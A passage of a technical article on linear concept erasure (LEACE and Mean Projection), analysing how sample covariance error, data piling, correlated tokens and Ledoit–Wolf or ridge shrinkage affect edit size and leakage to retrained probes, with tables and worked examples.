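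**More labels** supply that information most directly, at the cost already calculated. Unlabelled data may offer a cheaper route when the concept is strong. Suppose that the custodian classifies a very large balanced pool with weights S⁻¹δ̂ and recomputes the mean difference from the predicted labels. In within-class units, the new estimate converges to

(2q − 1)D + 4φ(t)·D̂/‖D̂‖,

where t = DᵀD̂/(2‖D̂‖), q = Φ(t) is the classifier's accuracy and φ is the normal density. An accurate classifier makes the first term dominate, and the estimate turns towards D. At Δ = 4 and γ = 0.1, the best attacker's accuracy drops from 62.3 to 50.7 per cent. At Δ = 1 it drops only from 60.5 to 58.8, since the classifier mostly reproduces its own error. These figures depend heavily on the Gaussian model. If the classifier's mistakes follow some other property of real inputs, such as image quality, the recomputed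 difference will include that property, and a larger pool will not remove the bias.

A structured estimate relies on an assumption about where the mean difference lies. If D lies in a known s-dimensional subspace, projecting D̂ onto it replaces d with s in the formula. With 768 dimensions, 10,000 balanced samples and Δ = 4, knowing a 50-dimensional subspace would reduce the attacker's accuracy from 60.8 to 52.8 per cent. Estimators that set small entries of the difference to zero are meant to give a similar gain when the entries that matter are not known in advance.

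If the structural assumption is wrong, part of the concept remains however much data is used. For example, if 5 per cent of the squared separation lies outside the chosen subspace, R cannot fall below 0.05Δ², or 0.8 for Δ = 4, which allows an accuracy of 67 per cent. The ordinary estimate gives a lower R once there are about five samples per dimension. A structured estimate also loses exact guardedness on the fitting sample, because the eraser no longer maps the sample mean difference to zero. If nothing favours one whitened direction over another, then by symmetry there is no reason to rotate D̂ towards any particular direction.

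**Removing more directions** sounds safer than it is. A second LEACE fit on the same sample finds nothing to remove, as the fitted class means already coincide. Fresh data do reveal a remaining difference, but using them for a second round has no advantage over pooling. Split a balanced sample in half, so that each half has error 2ν. After the first erasure, 1/R₁ = 1/Δ² + 1/(2ν). Erasing the direction that the second half reveals adds another 1/(2ν), so

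1/R₂ = 1/Δ² + 1/ν,

which is what a single erasure with the whole sample achieves. The two-step version deletes an extra dimension and gets nothing for it. The two removed directions span the pooled estimate and the difference between the two half-sample estimates. In the Gaussian model that difference is pure noise, independent of the pooled estimate.

Deleting an extra random direction removes on average 1/(d−1) of the remaining squared separation, so halving the leakage this way means deleting about half the dimensions. Jin and colleagues describe a related finding from the work on Mean Projection, that further rounds of iterative nullspace projection can act like random projections once a targeted projection has guarded the concept.

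Deleting many dimensions at once can still be worthwhile if the task does not need them. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the k directions in which the data vary most. If the custodian chooses these directions without using the labels and erases the concept within them, the formula holds with k in place of d and with the separation that remains in those k directions. With 10,000 balanced samples, going from 768 to 100 dimensions lowers ν from 0.31 to 0.04. If Δ stays at 4, the attacker's accuracy falls from 60.8 to 54.0 per cent. The recipient loses everything in the other 668 dimensions, including any task information.

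*Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that finds k directions of high variance perpendicular to the estimated mean difference and, optionally, to m further directions in which the groups' second moments differ most. Raising m increases fairness but reduces explained variance. The extra directions address differences in spread between the groups, so they don't make up for an inaccurate estimate of the mean difference.

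Lee and colleagues also define a finite-sample guarantee. With high probability, the retained variance must be within one tolerance of the best fair solution, and the overlap between the retained directions and the true unfair ones must be below another, ε. If the unfair subspace is the mean difference alone and the within-class covariance is the identity, keeping every direction perpendicular to δ̂ makes that overlap equal to sin θ. The leakage is then at most Δ²ε², so the same ε allows more leakage when the concept is stronger. At ε = 0.05, the best attacker can reach 54 per cent accuracy when Δ = 4 and 51 per cent when Δ = 1.

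## How sample covariance error enlarges the edit

The sample covariance has no effect on what the best retrained probe can recover, but it determines how far the eraser moves each point. Scale the reading vector so that its product with the removed direction δ̂ is 1, and call the result a. The eraser becomes

r(x) = x − δ̂ · aᵀ(x − μ̂).

The *score* of x is aᵀ(x − μ̂), and the eraser subtracts the score times δ̂ from x. The edit size is therefore ‖δ̂‖² times the mean squared score.

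### The vector with the smallest estimated variance

Every a with aᵀδ̂ = 1 equalises the class means of the fitting sample. LEACE uses the one whose score has the smallest variance on that sample. The variance is aᵀΣ̂a, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

1 = (aᵀδ̂)² ≤ (aᵀΣ̂a)(δ̂ᵀΣ̂⁻¹δ̂),

with equality only if a is proportional to Σ̂⁻¹δ̂. An investor who minimizes the variance of a portfolio at a fixed expected return solves the same problem, so some of the theory below comes from finance.

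Let Ŝ be the sample within-class covariance. Since Σ̂ = Ŝ + p(1−p)δ̂δ̂ᵀ, the variance of the score splits into

aᵀΣ̂a = p(1−p) + aᵀŜa.

The between-class part, p(1−p), is the same for every a. The within-class part, aᵀŜa, measures how much the score varies among inputs with the same label, and this variation moves points unnecessarily. In the eight-point example, the between-class part is 1 for both LEACE and Mean Projection. The within-class part is 0.5 for LEACE and 1 for Mean Projection, so their edit sizes are 1.5 and 2.

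LEACE minimizes the size of the edit as estimated from the sample covariance. Some directions have a sample variance below their true variance by chance, and a vector chosen for its low sample variance will put too much weight on them. New data have the true variance along those directions, so the edit is larger than estimated.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Suppose that the true variance is 1 in every direction. All the eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix are then 1, but those of the sample covariance matrix are not. In 1967, Marchenko and Pastur found how they spread out when d and n are both large. With γ = d/n below 1, the eigenvalues s of the sample matrix have density

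√((s₊ − s)(s − s₋)) / (2πγs), between s₋ = (1 − √γ)² and s₊ = (1 + √γ)².

At γ = 0.5, the sample eigenvalues range from 0.09 to 2.91. The spread depends only on γ, the ratio of dimensions to samples, so 2,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions give the same range as 200 samples in 100. According to Bouchaud and Potters (2009), in *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory*, the Marchenko–Pastur law holds even for non-Gaussian data, provided the entries are independent and identically distributed with finite variance. When γ exceeds 1, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero.

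Inverting the sample covariance matrix turns modest errors in its small eigenvalues into large ones. At γ = 0.5, the inverse of the top eigenvalue, 2.91, is 0.34, and the inverse of the bottom eigenvalue, 0.09, is 11.7. The correct value for both inverses is 1. At γ = 0.9, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.003 and its inverse is about 380. The reading vector weights each eigenvector by the inverse of its sample eigenvalue, so it gives the most weight to the directions whose variance the sample understates most. Bouchaud and Potters describe the same problem in portfolios, where small eigenvalues that are mostly noise can receive a large share of the investment.

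The sample eigenvalues still average 1, but their inverses average 1/(1−γ), and the squares of their inverses average 1/(1−γ)³. At γ = 0.5, the inverses average 2 and their squares average 8, while both averages would be 1 with the true covariance.

### Inflation on new data

The two averages are enough to compute the within-class part of the edit. Assume, as before, that both classes are Gaussian with the same within-class covariance S, and work in within-class units, where δ̂ becomes D̂ and Ŝ becomes V. The true within-class covariance is now the identity. For Gaussian data, the class means are independent of the deviations from them, so D̂ has no preferred orientation relative to the eigenvectors of V. Each eigenvector then carries about an equal share of ‖D̂‖², which gives

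D̂ᵀV⁻¹D̂ ≈ ‖D̂‖²/(1−γ) and D̂ᵀV⁻²D̂ ≈ ‖D̂‖²/(1−γ)³.

The reading vector in these units is V⁻¹D̂/(D̂ᵀV⁻¹D̂). Its within-class variance takes three values, depending on which covariance matrix LEACE uses and where one measures the result:

- With the true covariance, it is 1/‖D̂‖².
- With the sample covariance, on the fitting sample, it is 1/(D̂ᵀV⁻¹D̂) ≈ (1−γ)/‖D̂‖².
- With the sample covariance, on new data, it is D̂ᵀV⁻²D̂/(D̂ᵀV⁻¹D̂)² ≈ 1/((1−γ)‖D̂‖²).

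Sampling error therefore multiplies the within-class part of the edit by 1/(1−γ) on new data, although on the fitting sample the factor appears to be 1−γ. The argument holds for any true covariance S, so neither factor depends on S. *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016) derives both factors for portfolio variance, assuming that the constraint vector is independent of the sample covariance. With Gaussian classes, δ̂ is independent of Ŝ even though both come from the same data.

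Regression also explains this result. In within-class units, the ideal score uses only the coordinate along D̂, because the other d−1 coordinates don't help predict the noise in that one. In a finite sample, however, they correlate with it by chance. Minimizing the sample variance amounts to regressing the noise along D̂ on the other coordinates and subtracting the prediction. With d−1 predictors and n points, the regression explains a share γ of the noise variance in the fitting sample. On new data it explains none, and subtracting the prediction adds variance of γ/(1−γ), for a total of 1 + γ/(1−γ) = 1/(1−γ).

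The table gives each edit as a multiple of its value with the true covariance. The last two columns include the between-class part and are calculated for balanced classes.

| γ | Sample eigenvalues (true value 1) | Within-class edit, new data | Within-class edit, fitting sample | Whole edit, new data, Δ = 4 | Whole edit, new data, Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
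| 0.5 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.003 to 3.80 | 10 | 0.10 | 3.1 | 9.5 |

Sample covariance error affects weak concepts more because the within-class part makes up most of their edit. With the true covariance at γ = 0.5, this part accounts for 22 per cent of the edit at Δ = 4 and 92 per cent at Δ = 1.

Measuring the within-class edit on the fitting sample underestimates its size on new data by a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which is 4 at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.9. Measuring it on held-out points gives the correct size. The inflation shrinks quickly as the sample grows. Eleven samples per dimension keep it to 10 per cent, whereas limiting a retrained probe's advantage to one percentage point took about 1,600.

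### The mean difference that remains

The eraser maps the true difference δ to δ − δ̂(aᵀδ), so covariance error can affect the remaining mean difference only through the number aᵀδ. In within-class units,

aᵀδ = D̂ᵀV⁻¹D / (D̂ᵀV⁻¹D̂).

The average inverse eigenvalue, 1/(1−γ), multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. It cancels, leaving D̂ᵀD/‖D̂‖², the value that the true covariance gives.

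The cancellation is only approximate in a single sample. The spurious regression weights point in a random direction among the d−1 coordinates perpendicular to D̂, so they overlap slightly with the part of D that erasure did not remove. This overlap changes aᵀδ by about √(R/(n−d))/‖D̂‖, where R is the squared separation left after erasure. With 768 dimensions, 1,536 balanced samples and Δ = 4, aᵀδ is 0.89 and the typical change is 0.01. In the same setting, the within-class edit is twice its proper size.

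For a frozen readout with weights w, the gap between the class means is therefore almost the same as it would be with the true covariance. The readout's scores become noisier because the edit now contains random multiples of δ̂, and this noise makes the remaining gap harder to exploit. Covariance error reduces fidelity but does little to weaken protection. The matrix M_bad used earlier did lengthen the remaining difference, but its error was a fixed tilt towards one coordinate, while sampling error is spread randomly over hundreds of directions.

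Protection does depend on the covariance in erasers that compute the removed direction from a probe's weights. One procedure tested by Jin and colleagues fits a logistic probe with weights w, then removes the direction Σ̃w in the geometry of an estimated covariance Σ̃. If w were the least-squares solution Σ̂⁻¹δ̂ and Σ̃ were Σ̂, the two matrices would cancel and leave δ̂, as in LEACE. When the matrices do not cancel, the procedure removes a different direction. After one removal from 1,024-dimensional image features, the concept's AUROC was 0.639 with a covariance estimated from all 17,206 examples, and the median was 0.838 with covariances estimated from 200. The estimator also shrinks more strongly towards the identity in small samples, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

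### When there are at least as many dimensions as samples

The deviations of n fitting points from their two class means span at most n−2 dimensions. Once d reaches n−1, some direction is perpendicular to all of these deviations but not to δ̂. All fitting points in a class have the same value along such a direction, so the points form two piles, which statisticians call *data piling*. The *maximal data piling direction* is the unit vector that puts the two piles farthest apart. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) gives a formula for it based on the pseudoinverse of the total sample covariance. According to the same paper, Ahn and Marron (2010) showed that with fewer than n−1 dimensions, this formula gives the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant, which uses the within-class covariance.

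That formula is also LEACE's reading vector. Let Q be the orthogonal projection onto the directions perpendicular to every within-class deviation. Then ŜQδ̂ = 0, so

Σ̂Qδ̂ = p(1−p)‖Qδ̂‖² δ̂.

The pseudoinverse of Σ̂ therefore maps δ̂ to a multiple of Qδ̂, and the scaled reading vector is a = Qδ̂/‖Qδ̂‖². It ignores the within-class deviation of every fitting point, so each point's score is exactly z − p, and LEACE maps the point to

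r(x) = x − (z − p)δ̂.

This is the formula for Oracle LEACE, which EleutherAI derived for cases where the label of every input is known. Oracle LEACE makes the smallest possible edit that removes the covariance between x and z. It regresses x on the label, keeps the residual, and restores the overall mean. For balanced classes, it moves each class half of δ̂ towards the other. Ordinary LEACE does not receive the label, but with this many dimensions it can recover the label of every fitting point without error.

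The eraser scores new inputs less consistently than the points it was fitted on. With balanced classes, Δ = 4, equal variance in every direction and γ = 2, every fitting point has a score of exactly 0.5 or −0.5, depending on its class. Scores for new points average 0.33 in one class and −0.33 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.29 within each class. A model trained on the erased fitting points will therefore receive new inputs that the eraser has edited differently.

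EleutherAI warns that Oracle LEACE can also make a concept easier for a nonlinear model to extract, because the edit depends on the label. In its preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. It recommends ordinary LEACE for such uses, since a map that depends only on x cannot add information about z. That argument holds for new inputs but not for the points used to fit the map, because their labels helped determine it. When d ≥ n−1, ordinary LEACE's output on those points is identical to Oracle LEACE's.

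The inflation on new data is easy to compute when the within-class covariance is *isotropic*, meaning that the variance is the same in every direction. Q keeps about d−n of the d dimensions, and their orientation is random relative to δ̂, so ‖Qδ̂‖² ≈ (1 − 1/γ)‖δ̂‖². The within-class variance of the score is proportional to ‖a‖² = 1/‖Qδ̂‖². Relative to the true covariance, the within-class edit is therefore larger by a factor of

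γ/(γ−1).

As γ grows, the factor approaches 1 and the reading vector turns towards δ̂. LEACE then behaves like Mean Projection on new inputs, which is the right eraser when the covariance is isotropic.

*Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) distinguishes piling in the training data from piling in independent test data. It describes earlier work that found directions along which test data pile in the limit where d grows and n stays fixed. One way to construct such a direction is to project a linear discriminant with a negative ridge constant onto a low-dimensional subspace. A reading vector along such a direction would produce almost no within-class edit on new inputs.

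### The peak at γ = 1

The formulas for γ < 1 and γ > 1 both diverge as γ approaches 1. For 768-dimensional isotropic data, the inflation of the within-class edit depends on the sample size as follows.

| Fitting samples | γ | Inflation on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 384 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 640 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| 720 | 1.07 | 16 |
| 800 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 960 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 1,536 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
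| 7,680 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

Increasing the number of labelled examples from 384 to 720 makes the within-class edit eight times as large. Leakage to a retrained probe falls steadily as n grows, without the peak seen in edit size, so the extra labels improve protection but reduce fidelity.

Just above n = d, the sample covariance is invertible, but its smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and their inverses dominate the reading vector. Just below n = d, only a few directions are perpendicular to all the within-class deviations. δ̂ has only a small component along these directions, so a must be very long to satisfy aᵀδ̂ = 1. With fewer samples there are more such directions, and a becomes shorter because the pseudoinverse gives the shortest vector that satisfies the constraints.

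The same behaviour occurs in least-squares regression because the reading vector is proportional to the weights of a least-squares probe. When d exceeds n, the pseudoinverse gives the minimum-norm solution. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) derives the bias and variance of that solution by taking the limit of ridge regression as the penalty tends to zero. LEACE's reading vector is likewise the limit, up to scale, of (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹δ̂ as λ tends to zero.

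For a single binary concept, the damage lies entirely along δ̂. In isotropic data with variance σ², the true covariance would give a within-class edit of σ², out of a total within-class variance of 768σ². Inflating this edit by a factor of 25 brings it to only about 3 per cent of the total. A readout that depends heavily on δ̂ is harmed much more. Erasure with the true covariance leaves no variance along δ̂, but with 800 fitting samples it replaces the original within-class variance of σ² with about 24σ² of noise from the other coordinates.

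### Correlated tokens

The factors assume independent samples, but researchers usually fit language-model erasers to runs of neighbouring tokens. *Cleaning large-dimensional covariance matrices for correlated samples* (Burda and Jarosz, 2021) extends the Marchenko–Pastur law to samples whose correlation decays as e^{−t/τ}, where t is the number of steps between them. It assumes that every coordinate has the same decay, which is unlikely to be exactly true of tokens.

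Their law leads to new inflation factors if δ̂ is still independent of the error in the covariance. Write c = coth(1/τ) and h = √(c² − 1 + 1/γ²). The within-class edit is then γ(h − c) times its true-covariance value on the fitting sample, and

1/(γ²h(h − c))

times that value on new data. With no correlation, c = 1 and h = 1/γ, which recovers 1−γ and 1/(1−γ). The table compares independent samples with a correlation time τ of five steps.

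| γ | New data, independent | New data, τ = 5 | Fitting sample, independent | Fitting sample, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.47 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10.5 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Correlation between tokens makes the edit look much smaller on the fitting sample than it should. On new data, it does the most relative damage when γ is small, where it has roughly the same effect as dividing the sample size by c. The factor c is close to τ once τ exceeds a few steps. The peak stays at n = d because n correlated tokens still span n dimensions.

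The inflation is small when the fit uses many tokens. With the 4.2 million tokens used in *LEACE*, 5,376 dimensions and τ = 50, it would be about 6 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for independent tokens.

### Uneven spectra

Real representations vary far more in some directions than in others. Jin and colleagues report eigenvalues for the covariance of two sets of 1,024-dimensional video-model features. The largest eigenvalue was 91,000 times the smallest positive one in one set and 310,000 times in the other. Sampling error alone would explain very little of this spread, because the Marchenko–Pastur law gives a ratio of about 2.7 for 17,206 independent samples with equal true variances in all directions.

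When n exceeds d, an uneven spectrum does not change the inflation factor. It does change whether whitening is worth the added noise. On new data, the within-class edit of Mean Projection is δ̂ᵀSδ̂/‖δ̂‖², while that of LEACE with the sample covariance is ‖δ̂‖²/((1−γ)δ̂ᵀS⁻¹δ̂). LEACE has the smaller one when

γ < 1 − 1/K, where K = (δ̂ᵀSδ̂)(δ̂ᵀS⁻¹δ̂)/‖δ̂‖⁴.

K is 1 for isotropic data, so whitening with a sample covariance can only add noise. In the eight-point example K is 2, and for a population with the same K, LEACE would beat no whitening up to γ = 0.5. At K = 10, the limit rises to 0.9. K depends on the eigenvalues and on how δ̂ is spread over the eigenvectors, and it can reach about a quarter of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. For features as uneven as those of Jin and colleagues, a noisy whitening matrix could therefore beat no whitening until n is very close to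 d.

With fewer samples than dimensions, the factor also depends on the spectrum. When the sample covariance is invertible, it transforms consistently under rescaling or mixing of the coordinates, so LEACE makes the equivalent edit in the new coordinates. Jin and colleagues note that this consistency does not extend to pseudoinverses, eigenvalue floors or shrinkage, so the formula γ/(γ−1) holds for isotropic data but not in general.

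Uneven spectra can also produce a second peak. *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020) studies least-squares regression with d₁ strong features and many weak ones. When the strong features have much larger variance, the variance of the minimum-norm solution peaks again at n = d₁, where d is well above n. An eraser's reading vector should behave similarly. If 200 of 768 directions held nearly all the variance, a sample of about 200 could be a poor choice even though γ would be 3.8.

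The fitting sample is even more misleading when the data have heavy tails, meaning that a few inputs lie much farther from the mean than they would under a Gaussian. Bouchaud and Potters report that portfolio variance measured on the fitting data falls even further below the true value when returns follow a multivariate Student distribution, in which a shared random scale multiplies all the coordinates. Representations whose length varies strongly between inputs have a similar structure, so 1−γ is likely to understate the gap for them.

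## What Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and ridge regularization change

Sampling error enlarges the edit mainly through the small eigenvalues of Σ̂, whose inverses are far too large. The standard remedies raise those eigenvalues before inversion. Linear shrinkage replaces Σ̂ with the weighted average

M = (1−α)Σ̂ + αmI,

where m is the average variance of the coordinates and the weight α lies between 0 and 1. Ridge regularization uses M = Σ̂ + λI. Both matrices are positive-definite, so the eraser still equalises the class means of the fitting sample, and an optimal retrained probe recovers exactly as much as before. The remedies can change only the edit size and what fixed or penalized readers of the erased data see.

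### The Ledoit–Wolf weight

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, choose α to bring M as close as possible to the true covariance Σ. They measure closeness by squared Frobenius distance, the sum of squared differences between the entries of two matrices. Dividing by d throughout, let B be the expected squared distance from Σ̂ to Σ, and H the squared distance from Σ to mI. B measures sampling error, and H measures how unequal the true eigenvalues are. Because Σ̂ is unbiased, the expected loss at weight α is

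α²H + (1−α)²B,

which is smallest at α = B/(B+H). A noisy sample covariance calls for more shrinkage, and so do true eigenvalues that are nearly equal. At this weight, shrinkage lowers the expected loss by the fraction α, so a weight of 0.2 means a 20 per cent improvement.

B and H depend on the unknown Σ, but the data supply estimates. The sum B + H equals the expected squared distance from Σ̂ to mI, which the sample version estimates directly:

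Ĝ = ‖Σ̂ − mI‖²/d.

For B, Ledoit and Wolf use the fact that Σ̂ is an average of n matrices, one per data point. The scatter of those matrices around their average indicates how accurate the average is:

B̂ = (1/(dn²)) Σₖ ‖(xₖ − μ̂)(xₖ − μ̂)ᵀ − Σ̂‖².

The weight is B̂/Ĝ, or 1 if that ratio exceeds 1. Ledoit and Wolf assume a known mean of zero and prove that, in large samples with bounded d/n, the estimated weight performs as well as the best one. Their simulations suggest that the theory works well with at least about 20 samples and 20 dimensions.

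Shrinkage keeps the eigenvectors of Σ̂ and moves each eigenvalue s to (1−α)s + αm. The new eigenvalues are even less spread out than the true ones. This is deliberate, because the sample eigenvectors are also wrong. The direction with the smallest sample variance is usually not the direction with the smallest true variance, so its true variance is larger than the smallest true eigenvalue.

The eight points of the worked example give m = 2, Ĝ = 1 and B̂ = 0.875. The Ledoit–Wolf weight is therefore 0.875, which leaves very little whitening.

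### Two other formulas for the weight

If the data are Gaussian, the best weight depends only on n, d and the traces of Σ and Σ². Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009), in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, start from that formula, substitute a provisional estimate for Σ, compute a new estimate, and repeat. The iterations converge to a weight they call Oracle Approximating Shrinkage (OAS):

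α = [(1 − 2/d) tr(Σ̂²) + tr(Σ̂)²] / [(n + 1 − 2/d)(tr(Σ̂²) − tr(Σ̂)²/d)],

again capped at 1. They also derive a modified Ledoit–Wolf weight whose expected loss on Gaussian data is never higher than the original's. In their simulations OAS did better than both when samples were few.

Bodnar, Gupta and Parolya (2013), in *On the Strong Convergence of the Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator*, allow any fixed positive-definite target T and do not assume a Gaussian distribution. Their estimator gives Σ̂ the weight

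1 − (1/n) tr(Σ̂)²‖T‖² / (‖Σ̂‖²‖T‖² − tr(Σ̂T)²),

and gives T the remaining weight multiplied by tr(Σ̂T)/‖T‖². With the identity as target, the weight on mI simplifies to

α = γm²/Ĝ.

This is the Ledoit–Wolf weight with γm² in place of B̂, and it needs no loop over the data. In simulations with an identity target, Bodnar and colleagues found no significant difference between the two estimators. A target that reflected the true pattern of variances improved on the identity by about 40 per cent with three samples per dimension and about 20 per cent with half a sample per dimension.

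The formulas can give different results on small or irregular samples. On the eight points, OAS and the formula of Bodnar and colleagues both give α = 1, which is Mean Projection. A more important difference arises when some inputs have much longer representations than others. According to Ledoit and Wolf, the error of the sample covariance is about γ(m² + θ²), where θ² is the variance of an input's average squared coordinate. The estimate B̂ includes the θ² term, but the simpler formula omits it and so shrinks too little. Bodnar and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the data are a linear mixture of independent variables with equal variance, which makes θ² negligible in most high-dimensional settings.

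These formulas all assume independent samples. With the exponentially decaying token correlations considered earlier, the true B is larger by the factor c, which is about 5 for τ = 5, so the weight they give is too small.

### Shrinkage and ridge give the same eraser

Taking out the factor 1−α from the shrunken matrix gives

(1−α)Σ̂ + αmI = (1−α)(Σ̂ + λI), with λ = αm/(1−α).

M appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the binary eraser, so the scalar factor cancels. Shrinkage with weight α and ridge with this λ therefore produce the same map on every input, including new ones. The Ledoit–Wolf weight for the eight points, 0.875, is equivalent to a ridge of 14. Conversely, a ridge of λ is equivalent to a shrinkage weight of λ/(m+λ). The methods differ only in how people choose the strength. Shrinkage formulas calculate it from the sample, while ridge users usually fix λ by hand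 or tune it.

For a given λ, it still makes no difference whether the user starts from the total or the within-class sample covariance. But the formulas that set the regularization strength automatically can give slightly different values for the two matrices, because the separation between classes adds to the total variance.

### From LEACE to Mean Projection

A ridge reading vector is the solution of a simple trade-off. Among all vectors a with aᵀδ̂ = 1, it minimizes

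aᵀΣ̂a + λ‖a‖².

The first term is the variance of the score on the fitting sample, and minimizing it alone gives LEACE. The second term penalizes long vectors, and the shortest vector that satisfies the constraint is parallel to δ̂, as in Mean Projection. As λ grows, the reading vector moves continuously from the LEACE vector towards the Mean Projection vector, and the edit on the fitting sample never gets smaller.

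The ridge divides the component of δ̂ along each eigenvector of Σ̂ by s+λ instead of by the eigenvalue s. This barely changes the whitening of directions with variance far above λ. Components along directions with variance far below λ are all divided by roughly λ, so those directions are no longer whitened relative to one another.

With ridge λ, the eight-point eraser is r(x₁, x₂) = (x₂/(2+λ), x₂). The first coordinate is x₂/2 at λ = 0, as in LEACE, and approaches zero as λ grows. The edit size rises from 1.5 at λ = 0 to 1.88 at the Ledoit–Wolf strength and 2 for Mean Projection. Regularizing therefore has no apparent benefit on the fitting sample.

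The benefit appears on new data, most clearly near n = d. Sampling error makes a ridge act as though it were stronger. The general Marchenko–Pastur equation, which Bodnar and colleagues set out, implies that a ridge of λ on the sample covariance behaves in large samples like a larger ridge κ on the true one, where

κ = λ/(1 − d_eff(κ)/n), with d_eff(κ) = Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + κ).

Here the sᵢ are the true within-class eigenvalues and d_eff is the *effective dimension*. A direction adds nearly 1 to d_eff if its variance is far above the ridge and nearly 0 if its variance is far below. For isotropic data with variance 1, the within-class edit on new data is 1/(1 − γ/(1+κ)²) times what the true covariance would give. With 768 dimensions and 800 samples, this factor is 25 for LEACE, 2.1 for λ = 0.1 and 1.2 for λ = 1, so a ridge of one tenth of the typical variance removes most of the peak.

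### What a frozen readout sees

The effect on a frozen readout depends on where the concept lies. Take any fixed M, chosen without reference to the sample, and balanced Gaussian classes. The eraser maps the true mean difference δ to δ − fδ̂, where

f = δ̂ᵀM⁻¹δ / (δ̂ᵀM⁻¹δ̂).

Write δ̂ = δ + ξ, where the error ξ has mean zero and covariance (4/n)S, and let A = δᵀM⁻¹δ. The numerator is close to A, because its other term, ξᵀM⁻¹δ, averages to zero. The denominator also contains ξᵀM⁻¹ξ, which cannot be negative and averages (4/n)tr(M⁻¹S). In high dimensions the fluctuations are small, so

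f ≈ A / (A + (4/n)tr(M⁻¹S)).

For a readout with weights w parallel to δ, the gap between the classes is wᵀδ before erasure and about (1−f)wᵀδ afterward, since wᵀξ is comparatively small. Hence f is the fraction of the mean difference that erasure removes.

For M = S + λI, the trace in this formula is the effective dimension. Let Δᵢ² be the part of the squared separation along the i-th eigenvector of S, which has eigenvalue sᵢ, and let hᵢ = sᵢ/(sᵢ+λ). Then A is the sum of Δᵢ²hᵢ, and the trace is the sum of hᵢ. A ridge lowers both, but it reduces the fraction left only if the average of hᵢ weighted by separation exceeds the plain average, so the concept must lie mostly in directions of above-average variance. If the concept is spread evenly over all directions, the ridge does not change the fraction left.

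### A worked case

In an example with 1,000 uncorrelated dimensions, 100 have within-class variance 1 and 900 have variance 0.01. The example uses 2,000 balanced samples and Δ² = 16. With the true within-class covariance as M, A is 16 and the noise term is 4 × 1,000/2,000 = 2, so the eraser leaves 2/18, or 11 per cent, of the gap.

With a ridge of 0.1, each high-variance dimension contributes 1/1.1 = 0.91 to the effective dimension, and each low-variance dimension contributes 0.01/0.11 = 0.09. The effective dimension falls from 1,000 to about 173, and the noise term falls from 2 to 0.35.

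- If the whole concept lies in the high-variance dimensions, A falls only to 14.5, and the fraction left drops to 2 per cent.
- If it lies in the low-variance dimensions, A falls to 1.45, and the fraction left rises to 19 per cent.

These figures use a fixed M. When the sample covariance supplies M, the ridge of 0.1 acts like 0.109, which hardly changes them. The table adds the within-class edit on new data, as a multiple of its value with the true within-class covariance. With K = S + κI and d₂ the sum of sᵢ²/(sᵢ+κ)², the variance of the score that determines this edit is

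(δ̂ᵀK⁻¹SK⁻¹δ̂) / (δ̂ᵀK⁻¹δ̂)² × 1/(1 − d₂/n).

"High" and "low" refer to the variance of the dimensions that carry the concept.

| Eraser | Gap left, high | Gap left, low | Within-class edit, high | Within-class edit, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True within-class covariance | 11% | 11% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| LEACE, sample covariance | 11% | 11% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ledoit–Wolf strength, λ = 0.0074 | 6% | 12% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
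| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 2% | 20% | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Mean Projection | 1% | 58% | 1.1 | 25 |

An optimal retrained probe can reach 75 per cent accuracy after any of these erasers. Changing λ moves the gap measured with a frozen readout from 1 to 58 per cent but does not affect the retrained probe's accuracy.

When the concept lies in the high-variance dimensions, every increase in λ in the table helps or does no harm, and Mean Projection works well because the low-variance dimensions add little noise to δ̂. Mean Projection is a poor choice when the concept lies in the low-variance dimensions, because most of the squared length of δ̂ is then noise from the high-variance dimensions, and without whitening that noise dominates the reading vector. The Ledoit–Wolf strength is a reasonable compromise. It removes about four fifths of the excess edit in both cases and lowers protection by one percentage point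 in the worse case.

### A weight chosen for a different loss

In this case, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage lowers the Frobenius loss by only 6.4 per cent, because α is 0.064, but it cuts the edit inflation from 2.0 to 1.2. The effects differ in size because Frobenius loss measures absolute errors. Estimating a variance of 0.01 as 0.005 adds almost nothing to the loss, but it doubles the inverse, which the reading vector depends on.

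The Frobenius-optimal shrinkage strength also does not minimize the within-class edit. For the low-variance concept, that edit is smallest at a λ of about 0.016, roughly twice the Ledoit–Wolf value. For the high-variance concept, it keeps falling slowly as λ increases, until the eraser becomes Mean Projection. No formula based on Σ̂ alone can give the best λ for both, because the two cases have the same within-class covariance and differ only in δ.

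A criterion based on the inverse covariance would at least measure error in the matrix that the eraser uses. *Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator for Large Dimensional Precision Matrix* (2013) derives shrinkage weights that minimize the Frobenius loss of this inverse. But that loss also doesn't depend on which directions encode the concept, so minimizing it may not give the best eraser.

*Nonlinear shrinkage* removes part of the mismatch. It keeps the sample eigenvectors uᵢ but adjusts each eigenvalue separately, where linear shrinkage must move them all along a straight line. As Burda and Jarosz explain, the Frobenius-optimal choice is

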